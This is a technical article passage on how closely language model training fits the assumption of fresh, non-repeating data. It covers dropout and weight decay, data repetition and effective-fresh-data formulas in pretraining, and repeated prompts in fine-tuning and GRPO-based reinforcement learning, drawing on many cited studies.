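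*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer difference between training on reused data and training on fresh data. Small batches give noisier gradients, and many researchers had thought this noise helped networks reach solutions that generalise well. Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers and a small language model both ways, with several batch sizes (in one of the image tasks, ten epochs of randomly altered photographs stood in for fresh data). When the data repeated, small batches often gave a lower final test loss. When the data were fresh, large batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. This fits the proof, because if the steps already follow the gradient of the population loss on average, there is no overfitting for noise to prevent, and the only advantage of small batches is that each step takes less compute.

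### Dropout and weight decay

Dropout guards against overfitting by switching off a random share of a network's internal features at each training step. The original 2012 version switched off half of them. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 and 2019, used a rate of 10 percent, and Meta reported no dropout for the first LLaMA model in 2023. If single-pass training leaves no gap between training and test performance, dropout should disrupt each step for little benefit.

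Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested this directly. They pretrained BERT, which fills in masked words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. The dropout rates were 0, 10 and 30 percent, and some runs used dropout only for the first 35 percent of training, a variant that other researchers had proposed as a cure for underfitting. The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT models without it answered questions better after fine-tuning. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another the advantage was marginal. Early dropout hurt as well, and higher rates did more harm. (For the question-answering test, Liu and colleagues turned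 dropout back on during fine-tuning, because that stage ran for more than one epoch.)

The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the experiment doesn't explain why dropout hurts. But the result held for two quite different training objectives, and it matches what developers were already doing.

Some such precautions can still help when the data are fresh. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, can improve results in single-pass training too. The running mean shows one way this can happen. Suppose that the unknown $\mu$ itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner who divides the sum of ten numbers by 11 instead of 10, and so pulls the prediction towards zero, has an average error of $1 + 1/11$, or about 1.09, instead of 1.10. Neither learner has a gap between training and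 test performance, but the pull towards zero helps because ten numbers are few and the learner knows something about $\mu$ beforehand. The example does not show whether weight decay helps language models for this reason or by making the optimisation easier. Nor does it contradict Aitchison's view that Bayesian methods, which build in such prior knowledge, have nothing to add in this regime, because that view is about overfitting and calibration.

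### Other distributions, and data that depend on the model

Every step of the proof refers to the distribution $D$ that supplied the training examples. For a different distribution $T$, Grangier and Iter show that a large enough model trained on enough data from $D$ has a loss on $T$ of at most about

$$H(T) + \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, D)$$

the entropy of the new distribution plus its divergence from the old one. Recall the mangoes whose readings mean "good" 70 percent of the time at the first market and 40 percent at the second. A buyer with unlimited experience of the first market gives a probability of 0.7. At the second market this costs

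$$-(0.4 \ln 0.7 + 0.6 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.87$$

on average, of which 0.67 is entropy and 0.19 is divergence, after rounding. More mangoes from the first market would not reduce either. And if $T$ contains examples that $D$ never produces, the divergence is infinite and the bound allows any loss whatever, which leaves room for the out-of-distribution failures that unlimited fresh episodes do not prevent.

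The proof also needs examples that do not depend on the current weights, and a training program can break this condition without repeating any examples. Suppose a buyer's rule misjudges 20 percent of mangoes. Before each training step, a helper draws two new mangoes and hands over one that the rule misjudges, if there is one. The chance that the rule misjudges at least one of the two is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36 percent, so the error rate in the training log is 36 percent while the population error is 20 percent. The gradient is also biased, because the steps now reduce the loss on a harder mixture of mangoes than the market sells. This may be a sensible way to learn, but the training log no longer measures the population loss.

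Reinforcement learning agents produce part of their own data, because their moves decide what they see next. For a policy with weights $w$, let $\tau$ be everything that happens in an episode, $p_w(\tau)$ its probability and $R(\tau)$ its return. If the policy stays fixed during an episode in a new level, the return is an unbiased estimate of the policy's average return over all levels, so the first half of the proof survives. For the second half, the learner has to allow for the way a change in the weights changes which episodes occur. The standard formula is

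$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_w}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_w}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_w(\tau)\right]$$

An agent can estimate the right side from its own episodes if it played them with its current weights. An older policy produces episodes with different probabilities, so the learner must correct for the difference even if no level ever repeats.

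## How closely language model pretraining fits the assumption

In 2018, pretraining was far from the infinite-data regime, since developers trained models such as BERT for dozens of epochs. Over the next few years developers moved towards a single pass, and the idea that language models never repeat an example dates from then. The developers of several recent open models have partly returned to repeating data. They repeat the text they value most, and some publish how often.

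### How one pass became normal

In 2019, Komatsuzaki argued for training for a single epoch, mainly because of cost. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Komatsuzaki pointed out that collecting more pages would have been cheap, while the training cost tens of thousands of dollars. If a developer is short of computing time but not text, every gradient step should use new text.

Komatsuzaki recommended enlarging the dataset until no example repeats, turning off dropout and other regularization, and choosing a model size that gives about five tokens per parameter. The speedup over training for ten epochs was lowest for the smallest model (1.9 times, against 3.3 times for two larger ones), probably because small models overfit less.

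Scaling laws then built the single pass into the way developers plan a run. In symbols, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is

$$L = H + \frac{A}{W^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

where $W$ is the number of weights, $T$ is the number of tokens processed, $H$ is the entropy term and the other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed amount of computing, the lowest loss comes at roughly 20 tokens per weight.

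The formula predicts the same loss for a trillion different tokens as for 100 billion tokens read ten times, which doesn't matter when the data never repeat. Because its terms are added together, the formula also implies that having less text raises the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on small sets of text for many epochs and found that the increase in loss from having less text grew with model size.

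Training in a single pass also created an enormous demand for text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data as under 10 billion tokens for GPT-2, 300 billion for GPT-3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, a model from 2025.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition, so it already assumes that developers will train on good text more than once and is not a count of distinct tokens.

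Common Crawl, the public web archive that most developers start from, holds over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The same article puts typical training corpora at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, so most developers could still avoid repetition if they were willing to train on text of any kind.

Pretraining may not keep fitting the assumption. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. If weights and tokens grew at the same rate, each would double every year, and a developer who trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025 would need 300 trillion by about 2028.

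Good text runs short much earlier than text in general, and this explains most of the deliberate repetition in recent models.

### Duplicates and repeated sources

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that fits the assumption about as closely as a real run can. The developers assembled about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web, and trained on 400 billion. They sampled every source in proportion to its size, so the run used 89 percent of each and never repeated a document.

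Some repetition may have remained. Two of the web collections in the training mix, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, come from Common Crawl. Each collection's makers had removed duplicates within it, and the OPEN-1B developers relied on that work instead of filtering again, so the same page could be in both. The developers also split the text into windows of 4,096 tokens. A long document fills several windows, and if these fall in different gradient steps, the model has already learned from the beginning of the document when it reaches the rest.

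Other developers keep near-duplicates on purpose. Common Crawl collects pages in successive snapshots, and many pages appear in more than one. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company removes near-duplicates within a snapshot but not across snapshots, because this gave better results on tests of knowledge. Pages that recur across snapshots were more likely to contain relevant facts.

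*K2-V2* (2025) uses the number of duplicates as a rough sign of quality. A web document that had two to five copies gets a weight of 3, and the weight rises with the number of copies, up to 10 for more than 1,000. Web documents with more than one copy supply about 37 percent of the training mix, and those with a single copy about 20 percent.

The most detailed accounts of repetition come from developers who publish a figure for every source. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, do this for Soofi S, a model with about 32 billion weights. Its first training phase has 16.35 trillion tokens of raw text, which come to 23.05 trillion with the repeats. The ratio of 1.4 hides a wide spread. Medium-quality web pages get zero epochs, code from the web gets three, mathematical web pages get four, and a set of synthetic science and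 reasoning texts gets five. The top tenth of one German web collection gets 8.4. (The phase ended after about 20 trillion tokens, so the real numbers were probably a little lower.)

Droste and colleagues chose to train on better text again, although they had plenty of medium-quality text they could have used instead. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports a simpler version of the same choice, training for four epochs on about 570 billion high-quality tokens on the grounds that this can work better than one pass over a larger and worse corpus.

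*Olmo 3* (2025) compares two ways of allocating such repeats, using models with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. One method kept only the best part of the corpus and repeated all of it equally. The other repeated better documents more often, and it did better at every level of repetition tested.

Like Chinchilla with Wikipedia, a model can read one source several times in a run that uses less than one epoch of the whole corpus. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the number of repetitions of a source is

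$$r = \frac{h\,T}{N_s}$$

where $h$ is the source's share of the run, $T$ is the total number of training tokens and $N_s$ is the number of different tokens in the source. Suppose that a developer wants Icelandic to make up 1 percent of a run of 15 trillion tokens, but has only 10 billion tokens of it. The model will then read each one 15 times, whatever happens to the English text.

Poolside trained both of its models on more than 30 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion. That means little repetition on average, but the company found that it had repeated the most valuable parts of the pool excessively when training the first model. For the second, it used other language models to rephrase some of that text. Synthetic text made up about 13 percent of the mix.

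Whether a rephrased document counts as a fresh sample depends on what the model has to learn from it, because the wording is new but the facts are the same. Soofi S's training text includes German machine translations of English web pages from Nemotron-CC, the same family of collections that supplies most of its English text. A deduplication program would count an English page and its German translation as different documents. The translation is a fresh sample for learning German grammar, but for learning the facts on the page, training on both versions is closer to training on one page for two epochs.

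The infinite-data regime also requires a fixed distribution, but the distribution often changes during pretraining. Droste and colleagues changed their data mixture after about 20 trillion tokens, raising the share of German from 7.2 to 15.3 percent and lowering the share of English web pages from 50.3 to 36.4 percent. The training loss dropped sharply at the switch, which they attribute to the change of data, so the losses before and after it are not comparable.

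### Effective fresh data

How much damage repetition does depends on how much a model still learns from text that it has read before. One way to measure this is to train a model for $K$ passes over $N$ tokens, note its loss on held-out text, and then find how many new tokens a model of the same size needs to reach that loss in a single pass. This number, $N'$, is the effective fresh data. Yan and colleagues call the ratio

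$$E(K, N) = \frac{N'(K, N)}{N}$$

the effective reuse rate. If four passes over 100 billion tokens do as well as one pass over 370 billion new ones, the effective reuse rate is 3.7.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for this to a large set of training runs. As Yan and colleagues give it,

$$N'(K, N) = N\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

with $R^* \approx 15.39$. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, it gives these values:

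| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective fresh tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 197 |
| 4 | 400 | 373 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,637 |

The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. Three extra passes over 100 billion tokens are worth 273 billion new tokens, or 91 percent of the 300 billion processed. The sixteenth pass is worth only about 39 billion, and all passes together, however many, are worth at most 1,639 billion. This work is the source of a common rule of thumb that up to four epochs are almost as good as fresh data.

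The formula makes two simplifications that later experiments contradict. Under the formula, the effective reuse rate depends only on the number of passes, which implies that repetition works equally well for small and huge corpora. The effective amount of fresh data also never falls, which implies that an extra pass may not help but can't make the model worse.

### Larger datasets tolerate more repeats

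Repeating the data does not improve the running mean from the previous section, because one pass already gives the exact mean of the numbers. Most learners still have some optimisation error after one pass, and further passes over the same data can reduce it.

Yan and colleagues worked out how far this goes for linear regression with a well-tuned constant step size. While the number of passes $K$ is much smaller than $\log N$, the error above the best possible is proportional to

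$$\frac{\log(KN)}{KN}$$

This contains only the product $KN$, the total number of examples processed, so each repeat is worth about as much as new data. Once $K$ is much larger than $\log N$, the error is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{2N}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. $K$ has dropped out. The remaining error comes from the noise in these particular $N$ labels, and rereading the same labels cannot average it away. With a larger dataset this floor is lower, so it takes more passes to reach it.

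The effective reuse rate's logarithmic growth depends on a constant step size. If the step size shrinks during training, the rate cannot exceed a constant that depends on how much the loss's curvature varies between directions. The running mean uses a shrinking step and has only one direction, so it gains nothing from reuse.

Language models show a similar pattern. Yan and colleagues trained a model with 0.3 billion weights for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, and compared these runs with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. For each dataset, they recorded the number of epochs at which the effective reuse rate had fallen to 75 percent of the epoch count, then fitted a line relating this number to the logarithm of dataset size. If the logarithm is natural, the line gives about four epochs for the smallest dataset and about six for the largest. Extended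 to 15 trillion tokens, it would give about 13, but the experiment covered only a tenfold range of dataset sizes and one model size.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, varied the model as well. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights for 1 to 16 epochs and measured the single-pass loss for each size directly, instead of inferring it from a fitted law. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to one half after about

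$$K_{1/2} \approx 2.7\left(\frac{T}{W}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs. That is four or five epochs for runs of up to 20 tokens per weight, and about ten for runs of 300 tokens per weight.

These values are lower than the 2023 formula would suggest. At 20 tokens per weight, Chai and Xiong's formula gives about 5.5 epochs. Take the corpus of 100 billion tokens again. The 4.5 repeated passes contain 450 billion tokens, and at half value they bring the effective fresh data to

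$$100 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 450 = 325 \text{ billion}$$

The earlier formula gives 490 billion for the same 5.5 passes. Some of the difference may arise because Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and weight decay makes repetition less harmful.

About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single pass over the same text. No version of the 2023 formula can represent this, because the amount of effective fresh data would have to be less than the amount of data the model had.

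How sensitive larger models seem to repetition depends on whether the dataset grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million weights reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion weights reached it after fewer than 4. When they instead gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per weight, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near 4 at every size.

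The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and the order of the repeats. In a separate comparison of seven sources, the loss on code after 16 epochs was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while the loss on books had not risen. (Bits per byte is the usual next-token loss, measured in base-2 logarithms and divided by the length of the text in bytes.) Chai and Xiong also trained on each block of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch. This raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on the training text and the held-out loss, so a developer who watched only that gap would have chosen the worse run.

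### When more epochs do harm

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 150 million weights for 100 epochs on only 75 million tokens. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run, ending well above its level after one epoch. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found the minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs on sets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Both papers used tiny training sets for the size of their models. Chen and colleagues' model had half a token of distinct text per weight, compared with the usual 20.

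Precautions against overfitting become useful again in these conditions. Kim and colleagues studied this by training models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, a model with 300 million weights overfitted when trained for too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

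The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, which had 150 million weights, and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual 0.1. When weight decay, step size and number of epochs were tuned together, larger models were always better. The loss was estimated to approach 3.43 as the number of weights went to infinity.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged their outputs. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that the best model trained with the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match a large ensemble of large models.

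That figure compares extrapolated limits, since nobody can train an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large models. A more practical test supports the same conclusion. When Kim and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical text, repeated epochs and ensembling on 4 billion tokens beat the default method on 73 billion tokens.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation of why ensembles help. They study a simplified network in which random features stay fixed and only the final weights learn. Let $S$ be the average squared error of one model, and let $C$ be the average product of two models' errors on the same input. An ensemble of $M$ models then has the loss

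$$C + \frac{S - C}{M}$$

If $S$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.6, an ensemble of four models has a loss of 0.7, and no ensemble can get below 0.6. $C$ includes the errors that all the models share because they learned from the same data, while $S - C$ comes from their differences. Yang and colleagues fully solve the case with as many weights as training examples and no noise in the labels. In that case, further training keeps increasing $S$ but not $C$. The late rise in loss therefore comes entirely from $S - C$, which averaging reduces, and for many kinds of data a larger ensemble can usefully train for longer.

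The idea was also tested on real language models. With the same amount of compute, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide as each of them.

The same theory predicts that while compute is limited, repeating data hardly matters and the loss follows the single-pass prediction. Overfitting becomes a concern once the model size that a single-pass law recommends is comparable to the dataset size. The theory is about random features, so the exact threshold may not carry over to language models.

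Varying the input on each pass can also delay overfitting. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones, which moved the lowest loss from epoch 16 to epoch 28 and reduced it from 4.015 to 3.841. Xu and colleagues added a second loss on text with some tokens masked, on top of strong weight decay. They estimate that this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

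Such noise hurts performance when the data are fresh, much as dropout did in the single-pass experiments of Liu and colleagues. Chai and Xiong split the text into tokens slightly differently each time the model read it, which raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch but lowered it by 0.154 after 16. A developer who takes settings from single-pass runs is therefore likely to regularise too little when the data repeat.

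A model can train on a small source for far more epochs before its performance drops if the source is mixed with plenty of other text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued the pretraining of an existing model on 100 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with general text to make 5 billion tokens in total. Thirty epochs of the mathematics gave much better results than one. In a longer experiment, accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply. The loss on easily predicted tokens stayed near zero throughout, while performance worsened on tokens that were hard to predict.

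### Where the approximation holds

Chai and Xiong's experiments give a rough way to compare real runs. Relative to the same amount of fresh text, they found that repeating a whole corpus costs about

$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = \frac{(K-1)\,W}{N}$$

$z$ is the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of weights per distinct token. The larger of the two models in *Loop the Loopies!* has 20 billion weights and was trained for four passes over 570 billion tokens, so its $z$ is about 0.1, and the formula predicts that repetition raises its loss by 0.002 bits per byte. For Chen and colleagues' model at its best epoch, $z$ is 30. The prediction for the Loopie model could be far off, because the formula comes from much smaller models and the Loopie model uses only a tenth of its weights for each token, but the increase could be much larger than predicted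 and still be small.

The infinite-data assumption, though strictly false, is a good approximation for the average loss of a model trained for at most a few passes over trillions of tokens. Researchers can use single-pass scaling laws for such a run, and its training loss is close to a test loss as long as the mixture of text stays the same.

The assumption is much less reliable for individual sources. Chai and Xiong took half of a run's training text from a subset that the model read eight times, which raised the loss by 0.022 to 0.034 bits per byte, depending on the source and model size. With two readings, the increase was at most 0.004. These figures are averages over new text of the same kind, so they are a poor guide to memorisation.

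To apply the assumption to Soofi S's German or an assistant's knowledge of a rare programming language, we therefore need to know how many times the model was trained on the relevant data. Droste and colleagues observe that most developers disclose little more than a total number of tokens. A total of 30 trillion tokens could come from a single pass over all the data, or from a mix in which the relevant part was used 15 times.

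The approximation could also get worse quickly. Suppose that a developer has 30 trillion tokens of good text and trains a model with a trillion weights on it in one pass. The developer's compute then quadruples every year while the text stays the same. Chai and Xiong find that extra compute is best split about equally between weights and epochs, so both double every year. $z$ is about 0.07 after one year, 0.4 after two and nearly 2 after three. By the third year, training goes through the text eight times, more than the roughly six epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one.

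## Repeated prompts in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of language models

A developer can pretrain a model on almost any text, but post-training needs tasks that come with a good answer or a way to check one, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming problems with tests. These tasks are much scarcer. *Olmo 3* describes a set of roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. A model can go through a set of that size many times.

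### Tasks, answers and updates

Post-training can repeat a task, train the model on the same answer again, or use one answer in several gradient updates. Supervised fine-tuning for more than one epoch does all three, because each demonstration is the same text in every epoch.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers each time a prompt is repeated. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used 128 prompts per step and had the model write eight answers to each. A program checked the final results, and the algorithm then made eight gradient updates from the 1,024 answers. That is 128 answers per update, so no answer needs to be used twice. But from the second update onwards, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated.

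Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, calls the choice of task "world sampling" and the choice of what to try within a task "path sampling". New answers are fresh only in the second sense, and they can't make up for a short list of tasks. Suppose that a model solves half of all possible problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. If a researcher estimates its success rate from $M$ problems with $n$ answers each, the variance of the estimate is

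$$\frac{V}{M} + \frac{W}{Mn}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the success probability between problems (0.16 here) and $W$ is the average variance of a single answer within a problem (0.09). With 800 answers to spend, 800 problems with one answer each give a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. A hundred problems with eight answers each give 4.1 points, and unlimited answers to those hundred would still leave 4.0.

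By that reasoning, a training run should ask each question once and move on. The usual algorithms need several answers per prompt, however, because they learn from comparisons. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the studies below use, gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over the answers to the same prompt. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, the weights are all zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

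This probably makes repetition less harmful than in pretraining. The next-token loss keeps pushing the model to predict a repeated document with certainty, but the reward signal from a repeated prompt shrinks once the model reliably solves it.

A model's new answers to a prompt can also become near copies of answers it has already trained on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) examined a model's answers to 50 prompts from its reinforcement learning and found that, for most prompts, the answers fell into two to four stable patterns of reasoning.

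### How often a prompt comes back

Developers rarely explain how they chose the number of epochs for supervised fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the published figures. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned for two epochs on more than two million examples, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, for two or three epochs. LIMO was fine-tuned for 15 epochs on a small curated set.

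For reinforcement learning, *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the basic sum. If $K$ is the number of epochs, $M$ the number of prompts and $N$ the number of answers per prompt in each epoch, the total number of answers is

$$B = KMN$$

Wang and colleagues trained one model for 2,000 steps on a set of 1,209 mathematics problems. At 128 prompts per step, the number of passes was

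$$K = \frac{2{,}000 \times 128}{1{,}209} \approx 212$$

The model wrote eight answers each time a problem appeared, or about 1,700 answers per problem in total. In another run, each batch contained 128 copies of a single problem, and the model wrote about two million answers to it over 2,000 steps.

These are research runs on small models, and reports on larger models often leave out one of the numbers needed to calculate how often prompts repeat. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes training a model with a trillion weights on 480 different prompts per step in its reasoning stage. At that rate, a list as long as Olmo 3's would last only about 210 steps. The developers of Olmo 3 trained their largest reasoning model for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 with further epochs over the same prompts. Its score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 47.6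 to 68.1 percent on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Its score on a test of general chat fell by five points. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, while performance was still improving. They did not run a comparison on new prompts, so the result shows that repeats were useful but not that they were as good as fresh tasks.

The number of prompts in a list can overstate its variety. The Olmo developers examined an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, many from real chats, and found that a role-playing character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and another called Monika 1,243 times. They reduced the prompts to at most ten per character.

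The list of prompts also changes as the model learns. Before training the smaller Olmo model, the developers had it answer every prompt eight times and removed prompts that it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time. For the larger model, they filled each batch with prompts on which some answers scored better than others. Selecting prompts this way saves compute, but it breaks the independence condition even on the first pass, because the model's own answers determine which prompts it trains on. The success rate in the training log therefore covers only the selected prompts.

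### Many epochs of fine-tuning

In pretraining, a repeated token is worth at most about as much as a new one. Kopiczko and colleagues found a different result in supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions. They trained base models with no prior post-training for 51,200 updates of one example each, and varied the number of different examples. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

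| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The researchers chose the step size that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured fresh data. Olmo3-7B's gains levelled off roughly when it could predict nearly every token of its training examples. The smallest model reached that point sooner and then got worse.

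These models overfitted badly by the usual measure, as their loss on held-out demonstrations rose with the number of epochs while training loss approached zero. They still did better on the exams, so the generalisation gap in next-token loss was a poor guide to performance on new problems.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens. Olmo models trained for one epoch finished only 24 percent of their answers, compared with about 89 percent after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the one-epoch models couldn't score above 24 percent. In another experiment, models trained on solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bring out abilities the base model already had. If so, 400 examples are enough to teach a model how to write out solutions,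 though they would be too few to teach it the mathematics.

More data still helped when the number of updates grew with it. Training for 16 epochs on solutions written by a stronger model gave an average accuracy of 26.1 percent with 400 examples and 35.5 percent with 1,600. The main comparison therefore supports repetition when training time is short, but it doesn't show that a developer with plenty of compute should discard examples.

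### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang and colleagues reduced the training set further, to a single problem. In one of their examples, the pressure of the wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to find the speed. The answer in the dataset is 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already did most of the steps correctly and usually answered 12.7.

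The average score on six mathematics tests was 17.6 percent before training. It rose to 35.7 percent after training on the best single problem, 36.6 with two problems, 35.9 with the set of 1,209 problems and 36.7 with a set of 7,500. Accuracy on the single training problem was close to 100 percent within 100 steps, but test scores continued to improve for more than a thousand steps. The model eventually overfit. Its answers to the training problem became a jumble of languages with a correct solution mixed in, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

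These results are weak evidence that the number of prompts hardly matters, because the model can improve a great deal without learning any mathematics. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, it went from 36.0 to 63.4 percent without any rewards, when the algorithm only encouraged more varied output. Before training, it answered one test problem by repeating a single irrelevant word. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some examples, and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, to fixing the format of the answers, and one problem may be enough to trigger that change. *Prompt replay* (2026) also warns that Qwen2.5-Math responds to spurious rewards in ways that can invalidate such comparisons, and advises against using it as the only test model.

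The results for other models are less extreme. For a small Llama model, the average score rose from 17.5 to 19.0 percent with one problem and to 19.8 with 1,209. For a model that had already learned to write long solutions, the gain was 6.9 points with one problem, 9.4 with four, 10.5 with sixteen, and larger still with the full set. This pattern would be expected if a single problem can correct the format but further progress needs more varied tasks. A later study, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that a single problem designed to combine several sciences beat larger datasets on a range of reasoning tests. Much of the variety may then be inside that one problem.

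The continued improvement after the model had solved its training problem fits how GRPO works. Without the term that encourages varied output, test scores improved little after about step 150, when training accuracy had levelled off. With varied output, the model probably still failed now and then, so GRPO still had correct and incorrect answers to compare.

### Between one prompt and thousands

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured repetition in less extreme conditions. They fixed the total number of training examples and used either distinct mathematics problems or smaller subsets repeated to reach that total. Every subset had the same range of difficulty. Up to 25 passes, the error on new problems from the same source did not get significantly worse, but at 100 passes the model clearly overfitted.

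This tolerance for repetition is much higher than in pretraining, where the average repeated token loses half its value after about four to ten epochs. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues counted correct answers instead of measuring next-token loss, and they tested only mathematics.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a single run for 20 epochs on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. The model generated 160 answers per problem, or 1.2 million in total. Its success rates on the training problems and on held-out problems rose together for the first five epochs. After that, the training success rate rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while the held-out rate stayed at about 72 percent. By the end, the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight on most of the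 problems in its batches, so there was little left to learn from them.

The last 15 epochs also had a cost. On two harder tests, the chance of solving a problem in one try barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is

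$$1 - \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$$

Further training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it can make the model's answers more alike, which makes the model worse at problems that need an unusual approach. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved a larger share of the problems on difficult tests within 256 tries than the untrained model did.

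Repetition may be only part of the cause. Every update reinforces answers that the model already tends to give, so training on new prompts of the same difficulty might also reduce the variety of answers. Chen and colleagues did not do a training run on fresh problems, which could have helped separate the two effects.

Some developers bring back the most useful prompts on purpose. *Prompt replay* favours those that the model solves about half the time. If the success rate is $p$, the average size of the GRPO weights is roughly

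$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 1 when half the answers are right and 0.66 when one in eight is. This made early progress faster, but aggressive reuse led to an earlier plateau, and the ordinary method eventually caught up.

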